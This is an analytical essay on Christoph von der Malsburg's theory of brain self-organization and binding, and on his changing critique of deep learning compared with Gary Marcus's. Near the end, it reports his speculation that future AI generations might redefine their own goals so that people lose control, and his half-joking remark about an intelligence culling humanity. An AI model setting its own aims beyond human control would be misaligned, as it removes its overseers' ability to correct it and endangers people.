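# Christoph von der Malsburg's critique of deep learning

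## The theory of the brain behind the critique

Christoph von der Malsburg, born in Kassel in 1942, is a German physicist and neuroscientist who studies how brains wire themselves. He received his doctorate in particle physics in 1970 and then joined a Max Planck Institute in Göttingen. In 1973 he published a computer model of how cells in the visual cortex come to respond to lines of a particular slant. His 1981 internal report described what he called the binding problem, the question of how a network marks which of its active features belong together. He taught in Los Angeles from 1987 and also in Bochum from 1990, and he and his collaborators built face recognition systems based on his ideas. He moved to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies in 2007. He is now Fellow Emeritus there and has affiliations in Zurich and Winterthur, according to Rise of AI's short biography, *Prof.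 Dr. Christoph von der Malsburg*. In recent years he has argued that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, lacks the self-organization that he credits for the intelligence of animals and people. This argument relies heavily on his own theory of the brain, so the report explains the theory before the critique.

### How a deep network learns

Deep learning means training networks of many layers of simple units by adjusting the strengths of their connections, called weights, to reduce errors on examples. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The weights start as random numbers. An engineer feeds in an example, such as a photograph with the label "cat", the signals run through the layers, and a formula measures how far the output is from the label. A procedure called backpropagation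 then works from the output back to the input and computes, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight *w* then becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, a small step in the direction that lowers the error *E*, where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this process over a very large number of examples.

A language model is trained to predict the next word, so the text itself supplies the right answer. But von der Malsburg (2023), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*, stresses that such systems absorb their structure from masses of human-generated material. Backpropagation adjusts each connection using an error measured at the output of the whole network, whereas in his theory of the brain a connection changes only in response to signals at its own two ends and in the immediate neighbourhood.

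### Wiring that organizes itself

The human genome holds about a gigabyte of information, far less than a list of the brain's connections would. In *Toward Understanding the Neural Code of the Brain*, a retrospective on two of his early papers, von der Malsburg (2021) calculates that identifying the targets of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 33 bits per synapse, or 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits in total, which he rounds up to a petabyte. By his figures, learning cannot supply the rest, because people store only a couple of bits per second, or about a gigabit over a long life. He concludes that a short procedure generates the wiring, much as a few lines of code generate an endlessly detailed fractal. On this view, the brain is simple as measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest procedure that can generate it.

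This is a good argument against a genetic blueprint that lists connections one by one. It leaves open which procedure produces the connections, and the petabyte figure includes the exact target of every synapse, which may well not matter.

Von der Malsburg's proposed mechanism is network self-organization, a loop in which connections shape neural activity and activity reshapes connections until the pattern stabilizes. The standard example is the wiring from the retina to the tectum, a visual centre in the vertebrate midbrain. Neighbouring retinal cells end up connected to neighbouring tectal cells, although the fibres do not start out that way.

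Chemical gradients first guide the growing fibres to roughly the right region, where they make a diffuse set of contacts. Retinal cells fire spontaneously before the eye has seen anything, and they fire in local clouds because short-range connections let each cell excite its neighbours. The fibres carry this activity to the tectum, where short-range connections also gather the response into a local cloud. Hebbian plasticity, which strengthens connections between neurons that repeatedly fire together, then favours the fibres that run from one cloud to the other. Total strength is limited, so other connections from the same retinal cells or to the same tectal cells weaken. Then a cloud forms elsewhere in the retina and the cycle repeats. Because clouds overlap, a connection that links several pairs of clouds gains more strength than one that links only a single pair, and over many cycles the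 diffuse contacts narrow to a smooth map of the whole retina onto the whole tectum.

The process can also get stuck when separate patches of retina settle on maps that are each orderly but do not fit together. Von der Malsburg's remedy is to start with large clouds and shrink them gradually, so that the coarse layout settles before the detail.

A scheme from von der Malsburg's *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) explains why ordered wiring between the retina and the tectum prevails. It can be illustrated with two neighbouring retinal cells, *a* and *a′*, and two neighbouring tectal cells, *b* and *b′*. Neighbours within each sheet are linked, so if *a* connects to *b* and *a′* to *b′*, a signal from *a* can reach *b′* through either *b* or *a′*. Both routes have two steps, so the signals arrive at about the same time. A single connection is too weak to fire a neuron, but several together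 can do it. Each route therefore makes the other more successful at firing *b′*, and Hebbian plasticity strengthens both without comparing the wiring with a correct answer. If *a′* connects to some distant cell *c* instead, the second route is missing because *b* has no link to *c*, and the stray fibre gradually loses out to better supported ones. Von der Malsburg calls this mutual support between alternative pathways consistency, a term he relies on heavily in his later writing.

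This account is fairly well established for the retina and tectum. Von der Malsburg and the neuroscientist David Willshaw published a first simple model in 1976, and by his account their 1979 simulations covered the full range of seemingly contradictory experiments then available. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe, 2022) goes further and calls self-organization the only proposed mechanism that survived comparison with experiment. In his 2021 retrospective he is more guarded, recalling that he first favoured electrical activity, then switched to chemical markers, until experiments made clear that both play a role. The extension from this one projection to the wiring of the entire cortex is a hypothesis.

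Von der Malsburg's own 1973 model is a reason for caution. It started with random connections between eye and cortex, and its input was bars of light at various angles. Fixed links within the cortex made neighbouring cells fire together. Cells came to prefer particular angles, with neighbours preferring similar ones, as in real cortex. But the model needed structured images to produce this ordered arrangement, and a year later Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed that it exists before any visual experience. Von der Malsburg concedes the conflict, and in 2008 he co-wrote a replacement model that relies on waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth.

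### The binding problem

Self-organization is an account of where connections come from, but it does not yet explain how a pattern of activity could stand for a thought that has parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem as an objection to the neural network models of the 1980s, and von der Malsburg has repeatedly returned to their example.

In a network with one neuron each for John, loving and Mary, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" activate the same three neurons. The set of active neurons has no order, so it doesn't show who loves whom.

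The obvious fix is to give each person a separate neuron for each role, such as Mary-agent for Mary as the one who loves and Mary-patient for Mary as the one loved. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then activate different sets of neurons. But only the labels people give these neurons show that both represent Mary, so what the network learns about her in one role does not carry over to the other.

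The repair also fails when a sentence describes a second couple. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, add Bill, who hates Sally. The six active neurons fit "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well, because nothing ties Mary-patient to the loving rather than the hating. A separate neuron for every whole combination would remove the ambiguity, but the number of neurons would then grow with the number of possible sentences. They cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Adding links between the neurons does not help either, because a link in such a network can only mean that one unit sends activation to another, not that one is the object of the other.

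Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thought requires symbols with real parts, and that a network could provide them only by serving as the hardware for a conventional symbol-processing machine. Von der Malsburg accepts the complaint and rejects the conclusion. His 2023 paper points out that they offer no account of how the rules for handling symbols arise. He adds that "John loves Mary" resembles "Peter hates Carl" only for a system that represents John and Peter as persons, and loving and hating as relations between persons. Each symbol then needs a whole bundle of features, and the bundle needs binding in its turn. (The complaint concerns the networks of that period. In the same paper he grants that transformers, the network design behind current language models, are compositional: they build wholes from reusable parts whose arrangement determines the meaning.)

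### Binding by synchronous firing

Von der Malsburg had encountered the problem earlier, in neuroscience. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981), he traced the difficulties of conventional brain theory to one deficiency, its lack of any way to express relations between active cells, such as representing parts of the same object. He first proposed expressing these relations through timing. A neuron's firing rate would signal how well its feature matched the input, and the exact timing of its spikes would show which group it belonged to. Cells for one object would fire in step with each other and out of step with the rest. He also proposed that these correlations rapidly switch synapses between a conducting and a non-conducting state.

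In a 1986 model, von der Malsburg and W. Schneider applied the scheme to several people talking at once. Each neuron responded to one sound frequency. The frequencies in one voice start and grow louder together, and this shared timing quickly strengthened the links between their neurons. The stronger links tightened the synchrony further, until the neurons for each voice oscillated together. Experimental hints came later from Wolf Singer's group, which recorded from pairs of sites in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. The correlation between sites was strongest when one long bar covered both sites' receptive fields (the patches of the visual field to which the cells respond), and weakest when two bars moved in opposite directions.

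Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon objected in *Synchrony Unbound* (1999) that synchrony could at best signal the result of binding, while the hard part is to work out which elements belong together. The 1986 model does work out a grouping, but from a single cue, common timing, as von der Malsburg admits. Their numerical objection is harder to answer. If a cell has ten inputs that each fire ten times a second, four spikes fall within the same 5 milliseconds by chance only about once a second, so the cell could treat that coincidence as meaningful. But a real cortical neuron has 3,000 to 10,000 inputs and receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it sends. Coincidences therefore happen constantly, and the cell has no evident way to tell the meaningful ones from the accidental ones.

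They also proposed a test in which a monkey looks at several overlapping arrows. A brief cue marks one end of one arrow, and after a delay the monkey must shift its gaze to the other end of that arrow. Meanwhile, the experimenters record from two neurons whose receptive fields cover parts of the same arrow on some trials and parts of different arrows on others. If synchrony binds the parts of an object together, the two neurons should fire together more often when they respond to the same arrow. The monkey's choice shows whether it grouped the parts correctly.

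In his 2021 retrospective, von der Malsburg writes that the requested demonstration "never materialized". Related work also counted against his proposal. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) reported that spike synchrony in a motion-sensitive visual area depended little on whether features formed a group. Slower electrical rhythms showed an effect, but it was small compared with the variation between recording sites. He complains that neuroscientists then dropped the problem along with the proposed solution, and that they never took up the other half of his 1981 proposal, the rapid switching of connections. He suspects this is because connection strengths are difficult to measure in a living brain.

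Von der Malsburg had his own reason to change his approach, because his earlier model was too slow. That model of face recognition, from 1996, represented the image and each stored face as a sheet of feature neurons, and linked every image neuron to all stored neurons of the same feature type. It then ran the retina-to-tectum process from scratch. Clouds formed, the links between them grew stronger while competing links weakened, and the model selected the stored face that matched best. At an optimistic 5 to 10 milliseconds per cloud, a real brain would need between 10 and 100 seconds to recognize a face this way. The successor, published in 2008, stored ready-made pieces of the mapping and only had to switch them on. In that model, connections alone express the binding. Synchrony still guides the growth of new connections during slow learning.

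### Nets and net fragments

The theory that resulted treats a momentary mental state as a net, a set of active neurons that keep one another active through their connections. By von der Malsburg's rough figures, a cortical neuron has about 10,000 excitatory inputs, and perhaps one neuron in 10,000 is active at a given moment. If the wiring were random, a neuron would have on average 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 active input, but he estimates that it needs a few dozen to fire. With an average of one, the probability of ten or more is about one in nine million, and the probability of two dozen or more is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>, so the supporting connections have to grow rather than arise by chance.

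Net fragments, the small reusable pieces that make up larger nets, grow through the same loop as the map from eye to brain. Small patches of texture recur even though whole images never repeat exactly, so the same small groups of cells repeatedly fire together and Hebbian plasticity links them. Competition keeps each neuron's active inputs close to the necessary minimum. Since a neuron may need fewer than 100 of its 10,000 inputs at once, it can belong to many fragments.

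Activation has two stages. Incoming signals first excite between one in 1,000 and one in 100 neurons, far more than the final state will contain. A wave of inhibition then silences every neuron that lacks enough support from other excited neurons, leaving a net. The upper figure seems too high by his own arithmetic. With one neuron in 100 active, a randomly wired cell would have about 100 active inputs, more than the few dozen required, and would survive by chance. To remove such cells, it seems that either the lower figure must hold or the threshold must be stricter at first.

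Fragments stay active only where they overlap with others that fit, so the whole constrains its parts. Von der Malsburg illustrates this with a picture of a face whose nose looks like a seated person when viewed alone. A detector limited to that spot would identify it as a person, while a net that covers the entire face supports only its interpretation as a nose.

The theory addresses the "John loves Mary" objection by treating active connections, as well as active neurons, as carriers of meaning. Two images can excite the same feature neurons but activate different connections between them. This requires connections that switch as fast as thought, and the 2018 essay describes how fixed wiring could produce that effect. Several neurons represent the same feature, each with different partners. Input excites all of them, then inhibition silences all but the one whose partners are also active.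 This changes the effective connections without changing any synapse. The primary visual cortex has room for such redundancy, with about 140 million neurons for roughly a million fibres from the eye.

### Recognition as mapping

A cup on the left of the visual field excites different cells in the primary visual cortex than the same cup on the right. To explain how the brain recognizes both as the same cup, von der Malsburg proposes that a homeomorphic mapping connects the visual cortex to a stored net elsewhere in the brain. Its one-to-one links join neurons of the same type and connect neighbours to neighbours. The mapping consists of small bundles of fibres, each running from a patch of the image to a patch of the stored model. A control neuron gates each bundle and becomes more active the better the pattern arriving on the fibres matches the pattern at their targets. Control neurons excite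 each other if their bundles fit together smoothly, and inhibit each other if their bundles send different image patches to the same model patch. Through this competition, a coherent map and the matching model are selected. The choice of bundles encodes the cup's location. Because the bundles can be used for any object, on this account a single exposure to a new object should be enough to recognize it later in another position.

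He extends the idea from objects to general schemas. Applying a schema means finding a part of a detailed situation whose structure matches an abstract pattern, as a judge does when applying a clause of law to a case, or a listener does when hearing "John loves Mary" as subject, verb and object. In his terms, some sub-net of the situation maps homeomorphically onto the net for the schema. Behaviour would work the same way. A newly hatched gosling would have an inherited schema for "mother", match it to whatever fits, and store the details of the particular goose.

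The extension is much less secure than the case it starts from. Finding one network inside another is computationally intractable in general, as von der Malsburg acknowledges, but manageable for special kinds of network, such as flat sheets of labelled neurons. The nets must also be sparse, because if every neuron connected to every other, any mapping would preserve the connections and a match would be meaningless. The working demonstrations are in vision. The 2008 system matched facial images to stored faces, and *The Cooperative Network Architecture* (2024) describes a later implementation of nets for simple images. The 2023 paper claims that one coherent net would represent the sentence "John loves Mary", but it doesn't include a model that builds such a net.

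## Von der Malsburg's case against deep learning, 2018 to 2026

In July 2026 von der Malsburg published a short opinion essay, "KI braucht einen Neuanfang!" (AI needs a new start!), in *Physik Journal*, the magazine of the German Physical Society. He grants that current AI can absorb the human knowledge on the internet and reproduce it in flawless language. But he writes that this ability depends entirely on people, and that AI cannot cope with the natural environment without their help. He cites driverless cars and humanoid robots as clear evidence. He wants physicists to lead the search for a replacement.

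### Agreement with the teacher, agreement among connections

Von der Malsburg's central claim is that deep learning adjusts connections for "consistency with the given teaching material, but not for consistency with one another" (translated from the German). In his brain theory, connections are consistent when alternative pathways between neurons support each other. Training doesn't require this, so he concludes that deep networks have no access to the cooperative structures he regards as the real source of creative intelligence.

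A toy network shows what is right about this criticism. Two parallel connections, with strengths *a* and *b*, run from one input *x* to one output, and the network is trained to make the output equal the input. The output is (*a* + *b*)*x*, so the error is zero whenever *a* and *b* add up to 1. That includes *a* = *b* = 0.5, where the connections contribute equally, and *a* = 5 and *b* = −4, where their contributions partly cancel.

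But the same network shows a gap in the argument. If the error is ½(*a* + *b* − 1)²*x*², each training step changes *a* and *b* by the same amount, which depends on both. Connections that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, which is close to full agreement. This proves nothing about large networks, but it shows that a procedure can produce agreement without requiring it. Von der Malsburg gives no argument for moving from the claim that agreement is not required to the claim that it is out of reach.

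His own earlier work also weakens the contrast with the brain. In 2022 von der Malsburg and colleagues compared self-organization to a form of gradient descent in which each neuron has a separate quantity to reduce. Deep learning also uses gradient descent, so on that description both brains and deep networks adjust their connections to reduce some quantity.

Von der Malsburg appeals to physics because he thinks mind arises from neurons much as atoms organize themselves into molecules, and molecules into solids and liquids with properties that no single molecule has. Physicists, he thinks, are familiar with such collective effects. He cites synergetics, the physicist Hermann Haken's theory of self-organizing systems, as an example of the thinking he wants, and calls current AI "stamp collecting" (*Briefmarkensammeln*) by comparison.

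### The moving grid and the squirrel

The essay's one model is a simple account of how newborns pick out moving objects. It treats the primary visual cortex as a flat grid of sites. Each site can take one of many states, which represent different speeds and directions of image motion at that point. Nearby sites reinforce each other if their velocities are roughly equal and suppress each other if they clearly differ. Physicists call this a Potts model. In their usual notation, the grid has an energy *E* = −Σ*J*(*v<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*), summed over pairs of nearby sites, where *J* is positive for similar velocities and negative for very different ones. The grid settles into low-energy states that also fit the incoming signals.

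When a leaf drifts across a motionless branch, the sites covering the leaf support one another, and so do the sites covering the branch. A site with an ambiguous signal takes on the velocity that its neighbours support. The leaf then stands out as one region that can be processed further as a unit.

The model works because neighbouring points on a solid object usually move together, and the modeller has written that fact into the interactions. It therefore shows how a built-in assumption can group points, but not where the assumption comes from. In his 2018 essay, von der Malsburg described how the brain might build on grouping by motion. Infants stare, which holds the background still on the retina so that the brain can filter it out. Moving objects remain, and the brain can store them after a single encounter. It can then use the stored objects to derive rules for grouping things that don't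 move.

Developmental research supports this order. According to *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025), infants first separate objects by the motion and arrangement of surfaces, and only later use the static cues that adults also rely on. The paper also suggests that infants first build crude models of objects and then refine them, which fits less well with the 2026 essay's claim that brains interpret their surroundings as coherent objects from the beginning.

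As an example of inborn competence, von der Malsburg writes in the essay that every squirrel is competent from birth, understands its environment without prior learning, jumps safely from branch to branch, finds food and avoids danger. This is wrong as stated. Squirrels are born blind, deaf and naked, and their eyes and ears open at about four weeks, according to Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Breeding Biology*. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources says grey squirrels begin to explore outside the nest at about seven weeks and are not weaned until nine. Red squirrels nurse in the nest for about 45 days before they emerge, according to the University of Arizona.

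So a young grey squirrel has had about three weeks of sight before it ventures out. The delay doesn't prove that it learns to jump, since the skill could mature on its own schedule, as teeth do. To find out, someone would have to raise squirrels without the relevant experience. The gosling in von der Malsburg's 2018 essay, which fixes on its mother right after hatching, is a much better case.

### The information argument

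Von der Malsburg also argues quantitatively that brains owe most of their structure to neither genes nor experience. He estimates that listing the brain's connections would take 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about half a million times what the genome holds at 2 bits for each of its 3.3 billion bases.

By von der Malsburg's figures, experience doesn't close the gap. In his 2021 retrospective, he estimates that a virtual-reality program of a few gigabytes could simulate the environment in which a child grows up, citing the computer game *Robinson: The Journey* as an example. Genes and environment together would then supply perhaps 10 gigabytes, and he attributes the rest to network self-organization. In an interview for *What can Artificial Intelligence do?* (2019), published by the German testing and certification company TÜV Nord, he credited self-organization with 99.99 percent of the brain's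 structure.

The calculation rules out a genetic list of connections, but it doesn't establish that the connections are orderly, because chance could also supply the information that the genes don't. The rule "connect each of 10<sup>10</sup> neurons to 10,000 others at random" fits on one line and produces a network with no order. Listing that network's 10<sup>14</sup> connections would still take the full 3.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

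A program can produce something with much higher Kolmogorov complexity than its own only if it draws random numbers. Brain development has plenty of randomness to draw on, including the spontaneous firing that self-organization needs. Von der Malsburg and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their 2022 paper that the dominance of regularity in the brain is a logical consequence of the small information supply. Better evidence for order comes from the wiring between retina and tectum, where irregular firing reliably leads to a smooth map, and this evidence does not depend on calculating the information supply.

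Other researchers have drawn a different conclusion from nearly the same numbers. *Lost in translation* compares about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits in the genome with at least 10<sup>14</sup> bits in the synapses, counting only one bit per synapse. It concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. Two brains could still follow the same general plan while differing in nearly every detail, but the numbers alone don't show how much of the brain is plan and how much is detail.

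In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome encodes in compressed form, through what he calls a genomic bottleneck. The squirrel example would support his argument as well as von der Malsburg's. Zador thinks evolution has refined the particular rules that the genome carries. Von der Malsburg and his Zurich co-authors accept a genetic sketch but add emergence as a third factor besides nature and nurture, and they expect one general process to produce most of the wiring. Neither proposal needs more than a gigabyte of genetic information, so the amount of information cannot decide between them.

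Computer models of the bottleneck support the premise that a small generator can produce useful wiring. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes several such algorithms, including one in which a small "genomic" network computes the connection strengths of a larger one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes two nested loops, an inner one for learning during life and an outer one for evolution. The narrow channel between them favours simple, reusable circuit patterns. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), the generated weights worked as well as directly trained ones on both test tasks, although far more compressible.

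However, these results weaken the case against deep learning. The 2026 study used gradient descent as a stand-in for evolution and left explicit evolutionary algorithms to future work. Deep learning's usual training method can therefore find a short rule that generates a working network, at least at this small scale, so the need for such a rule is no reason to abandon deep learning.

### How much data does a child get?

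Von der Malsburg often contrasts how little material children need to learn with the masses of data used to train AI. In a talk at a Zurich university on 17 November 2021, he estimated both amounts. In his slides, *Human Learning vs. ANN Learning* (von der Malsburg, 2021), he assumes that a child receives 1 megabit per sensation and five sensations per second for eight hours a day, which comes to about 160 terabits over three years. The language model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which comes to 6 terabits at 20 bits per token.

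By this count the child gets about 27 times as much data as GPT-3. Von der Malsburg replies that the child's stream has a simple source, because a virtual-reality program of less than 10 gigabytes, or 80 gigabits, could generate it. That is 75 times less than GPT-3's training text. So whether the child or the machine needs more data depends on whether one counts the raw stream or the program that could generate it.

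Comparing the child's program with the machine's raw text isn't fair, though, because text is repetitive too. A program that captured its grammar, its subject matter and the habits of its writers might be much shorter than 6 terabits, but nobody knows how much shorter. The child's figures are also rough guesses, and a different value for the size of a sensation would change the total a lot.

His more interesting point is that the child must learn to interpret the stream without being given the program. A graphics program computes an image from a description of objects, light and viewpoint, while vision has to infer the description from the image. Many descriptions fit any one image, so the brain needs prior assumptions to choose between them. In the talk, von der Malsburg illustrates the benefit with a child who has seen a cat, a dog and a horse and needs only one picture to recognize an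 okapi. This is impressive, but the child has already had years of raw input by then, so the example doesn't show that the child needed little data overall.

### A changing verdict

In 2019 von der Malsburg told TÜV Nord that AI was stagnating intellectually, because deep learning went back to ideas that Frank Rosenblatt had published in 1962 and had only now found enough computing power and data. He said it learned entirely from the statistics of answers that people dictated from outside. He acknowledged that object recognition and the translation of standard texts worked well, but said that systems reached their limits with complicated chains of reasoning and could not apply an abstract principle such as "never cause any damage" to a new situation. These remarks describe the systems of 2019, and later models have made the one about reasoning out of date.

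Two years later, in the 2021 retrospective, von der Malsburg turned to the transformers behind current language models. He wrote that they had evidently provided a neural framework broad enough to represent mental content, and that they contain an equivalent of dynamic connections. This was a large concession, since he had been calling for rapidly switching connections since 1981. But he called the framework "totally passive", because it needed exhaustive training material and could not generalize beyond the examples it had seen.

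The talk from the same year is warmer in tone. In its slides, von der Malsburg lists the ability of neural circuits to represent language among the achievements of AI, and counts Noam Chomsky as refuted and John Searle as vindicated. Presumably he meant that networks had learned language without an inborn grammar, which Chomsky thought impossible, and that they handled symbols without understanding them, as Searle had warned. He also discussed the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" and concluded that structure should develop on its own rather than be built in by engineers. Advocates of ever larger networks agree with him on that point. He left behaviour, semantics and generalization as open problems, and asked whether scale would solve them or whether AI needed further scientific breakthroughs.

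*A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) names two faults in current systems. The first is a weak inductive bias, meaning that their built-in assumptions are not strong enough to let them generalize far beyond the examples people provide. The second is low autonomy, because people choose the narrow goals, collect the data and tune the design for each application. An animal has inborn drives that pick out what matters in a scene, so it has fewer possible causes to consider when something goes well or badly. Von der Malsburg and his co-authors still described artificial neural networks as lacking compositionality at that time.

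In 2023 von der Malsburg dropped that charge. He wrote that the structures in transformer systems are compositional and that the systems exploit systematicity "to full extent", as their translations between languages demonstrate. Systematicity means that a system able to handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John". A system that fully exploits it can handle combinations that were not in its training data, which is hard to reconcile with his claim two years earlier that transformers cannot go beyond their examples. He even called the new systems a proof of principle that mind is possible on a physical basis.

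One of von der Malsburg's remaining objections in 2023 was that machine learning extracts regularities from data that people have already structured, so he suggested thinking of its algorithms as copying devices. He also objected that the systems lacked drives of their own and could not learn directly from the environment, and that researchers could not read what the systems had learned because the trained matrices looked like random noise. He called this having "a mind in a bottle" without being able to make sense of it. This last objection is about human understanding, though, and a network could be both intelligent and unreadable, as brains largely are.

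With Zurich colleagues he narrowed the criticism further in *The Cooperative Network Architecture*. In its March 2025 version, they acknowledge AI's "remarkable capabilities" in images, text and speech, but criticize computer vision for struggling with noise, hidden parts and changed viewing conditions, and for often needing large datasets and extensive supervision. Their proposed alternative itself runs on a standard convolutional network, a deep-learning design that applies the same small filters across an image.

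The 2026 essay is broader and harsher again. Von der Malsburg still criticizes deep learning for depending on human material and failing in natural surroundings. He doesn't repeat his old charge about compositionality or mention his 2023 concession, drives or unreadable matrices. His main objection is now the lack of consistency among connections. But if transformers can already build structured wholes, as he granted in 2023, he needs to show what this consistency would add. He says it would add creativity, but doesn't describe a task that would reveal the difference.

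The objection that deep learning depends on people is also weaker than it seems. The 2022 paper attributes the superiority of human over animal intelligence to a rich stock of schemas that people acquire from their culture, many of them in words. Humans, too, get most of what they know from other people. But a child also has inborn goals and direct contact with the world, and von der Malsburg's argument has to rest on this difference.

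### General AI and its dangers

Von der Malsburg has never held that machines cannot be intelligent. In a footnote to the 2018 essay, he wrote that research on the neural code was drifting towards a crisis, the creation of artificial brains, which some call the Singularity. He considered public excitement, sufficient computing power, fields of application and gigantic investment funds to be in place or nearly so. He compared the situation to a huge body of water behind a dam, and wrote that correct answers to the questions about the neural code would be enough to break the dam.

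A year later he sounded far more relaxed about the timing. In an interview with TÜV Nord, he said the prediction by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and others that a superintelligent machine would exist within 20 years came from "crazy people who know nothing about the subject". He said reputable experts, whom he didn't name, believed that true AI was more than 200 years away. But he also said that a correct answer to the binding problem could make an intelligent and conscious machine a reality very quickly.

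The two statements are compatible if the 200-year estimate assumes that nobody has the crucial idea. But von der Malsburg thinks he has it, and his 2018 essay closes with his answers to the questions that were supposedly blocking progress. On his own premises, the long estimate should have given him little comfort. The lack of a breakthrough since then suggests either that his answers are incomplete or that progress required more than correct answers.

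He does take loss of control seriously. He told the interviewer that designers would have to give a first generation of truly intelligent machines its goals, because goals do not develop by themselves. Those machines could then reflect on their goals and define new ones for a second generation, and "at some point we could lose control". His demand for autonomy therefore carries a risk. He later counted the absence of drives among the deficits of AI, but in his 2019 account those same drives make it possible for machines to set their own aims.

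He doubted that anyone would stop the development, because the economy rewards automation and so makes people superfluous. For now, he blamed human wrongdoers, who could already use AI to manipulate individuals and elections or to build weapons. He thought international agreements could restrain automatic weapons, and compared these weapons to the atomic bomb, which he believed had probably prevented war.

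The greater danger, he said, was that human lives were becoming meaningless. People have an instinct to struggle for their living every day alongside others they trust, and a society devoted to more consumption and less work takes that struggle away, a process AI could complete. He added, perhaps half in jest, that one might almost hope for a higher intelligence that made people work hard again, though it might also decide that humanity was a plague that needed culling.

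## How Gary Marcus, other critics and defenders of deep learning differ from him

Other critics of deep learning often share several of von der Malsburg's complaints, but rarely his explanation of what is missing. When he and his colleagues wrote in 2022 of the "grave limitations" of contemporary AI, the first work they cited was by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. Marcus also thinks deep learning needs too much data and generalizes too little, but he wants people to supply the missing structure, whereas von der Malsburg wants it to grow. Defenders of deep learning think training already produces this structure.

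### Marcus's limits and his remedy

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten limits of deep learning as it then stood. It needed vast numbers of examples, and what it learned transferred poorly to slightly different tasks. It had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a sentence, and it was poor at inferring what a text implies but does not state. It was opaque, made little use of existing knowledge, did not distinguish causation from correlation, and relied on the world being stable. Users could not fully trust its answers, and engineers found it hard to build reliable systems with it.

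Marcus cited a DeepMind technique that played the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. He also cited a test of sixteen systems that answered questions about short texts. Their average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent when researchers inserted distracting sentences.

Marcus thought many of these problems arose because networks do well on cases close to their training examples but badly on cases outside that range. In 1997 he had trained small networks to output the same number they were given, with one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit. He trained them only on even numbers, whose last binary digit is always 0. The networks then copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on all the odd ones, answering 14 for 15, for example.

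The failure occurs because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it. The input unit for the last digit never carried a signal during training, so the weights leading from it never changed. Meanwhile, the output unit for that digit learned to stay off.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many. He proposed joining it to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. The equation *f* = *ma*, for example, works for any values of *m* and *a*, including ones nobody has tried. Under his proposal, neural networks would handle perception, and symbols would handle inference and abstraction. He also suggested borrowing from the innate machinery of the human mind, including a way to represent variables and the early notions of space, time and objects that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studies in infants.

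Some items on Marcus's 2018 list no longer hold. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Three years later, Google's chatbot LaMDA could apply a newly defined term, as Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas recalled in an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab. Today's language models also easily answer the common-sense questions that Marcus thought were beyond deep learning, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin.

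Marcus's remedy has hardly changed. *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) reports that his September 2025 essay in the New York Times called for proper world models (internal representations of how the world works), core knowledge in place of learning from scratch, and a mix of neural and symbolic tools. That December, he told Marketplace (2025) that people should program some of the world's rules into the algorithms.

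Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, say that neuro-symbolic hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. They define these hybrids broadly enough to include AlphaGeometry, in which a language model and a symbolic deduction engine search for geometry proofs together, and language models that write and run code. On that definition, much recent progress in AI supports Marcus's thesis. The broad definition also makes the thesis harder to test, because few leading systems now work without symbolic tools of this kind.

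Marcus interpreted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in the same way. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance over several months. He also credited the symbolic proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, which people had built up over years. He doubts the success will spread to medicine and business because they have nothing comparable.

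Much of Marcus's other recent writing is about money and reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that training costs and competition leave little room for profit. This could be true even if he is wrong about how machines should acquire structure.

### Where the rules come from

In his 2023 paper, von der Malsburg complained that Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of the symbolic tradition has "not a single word" on how its rules arise. He doesn't name Marcus there, but the objection applies to any proposal in which people write the rules. The longest-running attempt to write such rules is Cyc, which began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million common-sense statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told the magazine that turning common sense into mathematics this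 way was "almost surely a bad idea", partly because everyday rules have so many exceptions. Marcus can answer that people need to supply only a core and learning can add the rest. Some researchers on Marcus's side go further. Jiayuan Mao, who combines neural and symbolic methods in robots, hopes that future systems will invent their own symbols, which would largely meet von der Malsburg's objection.

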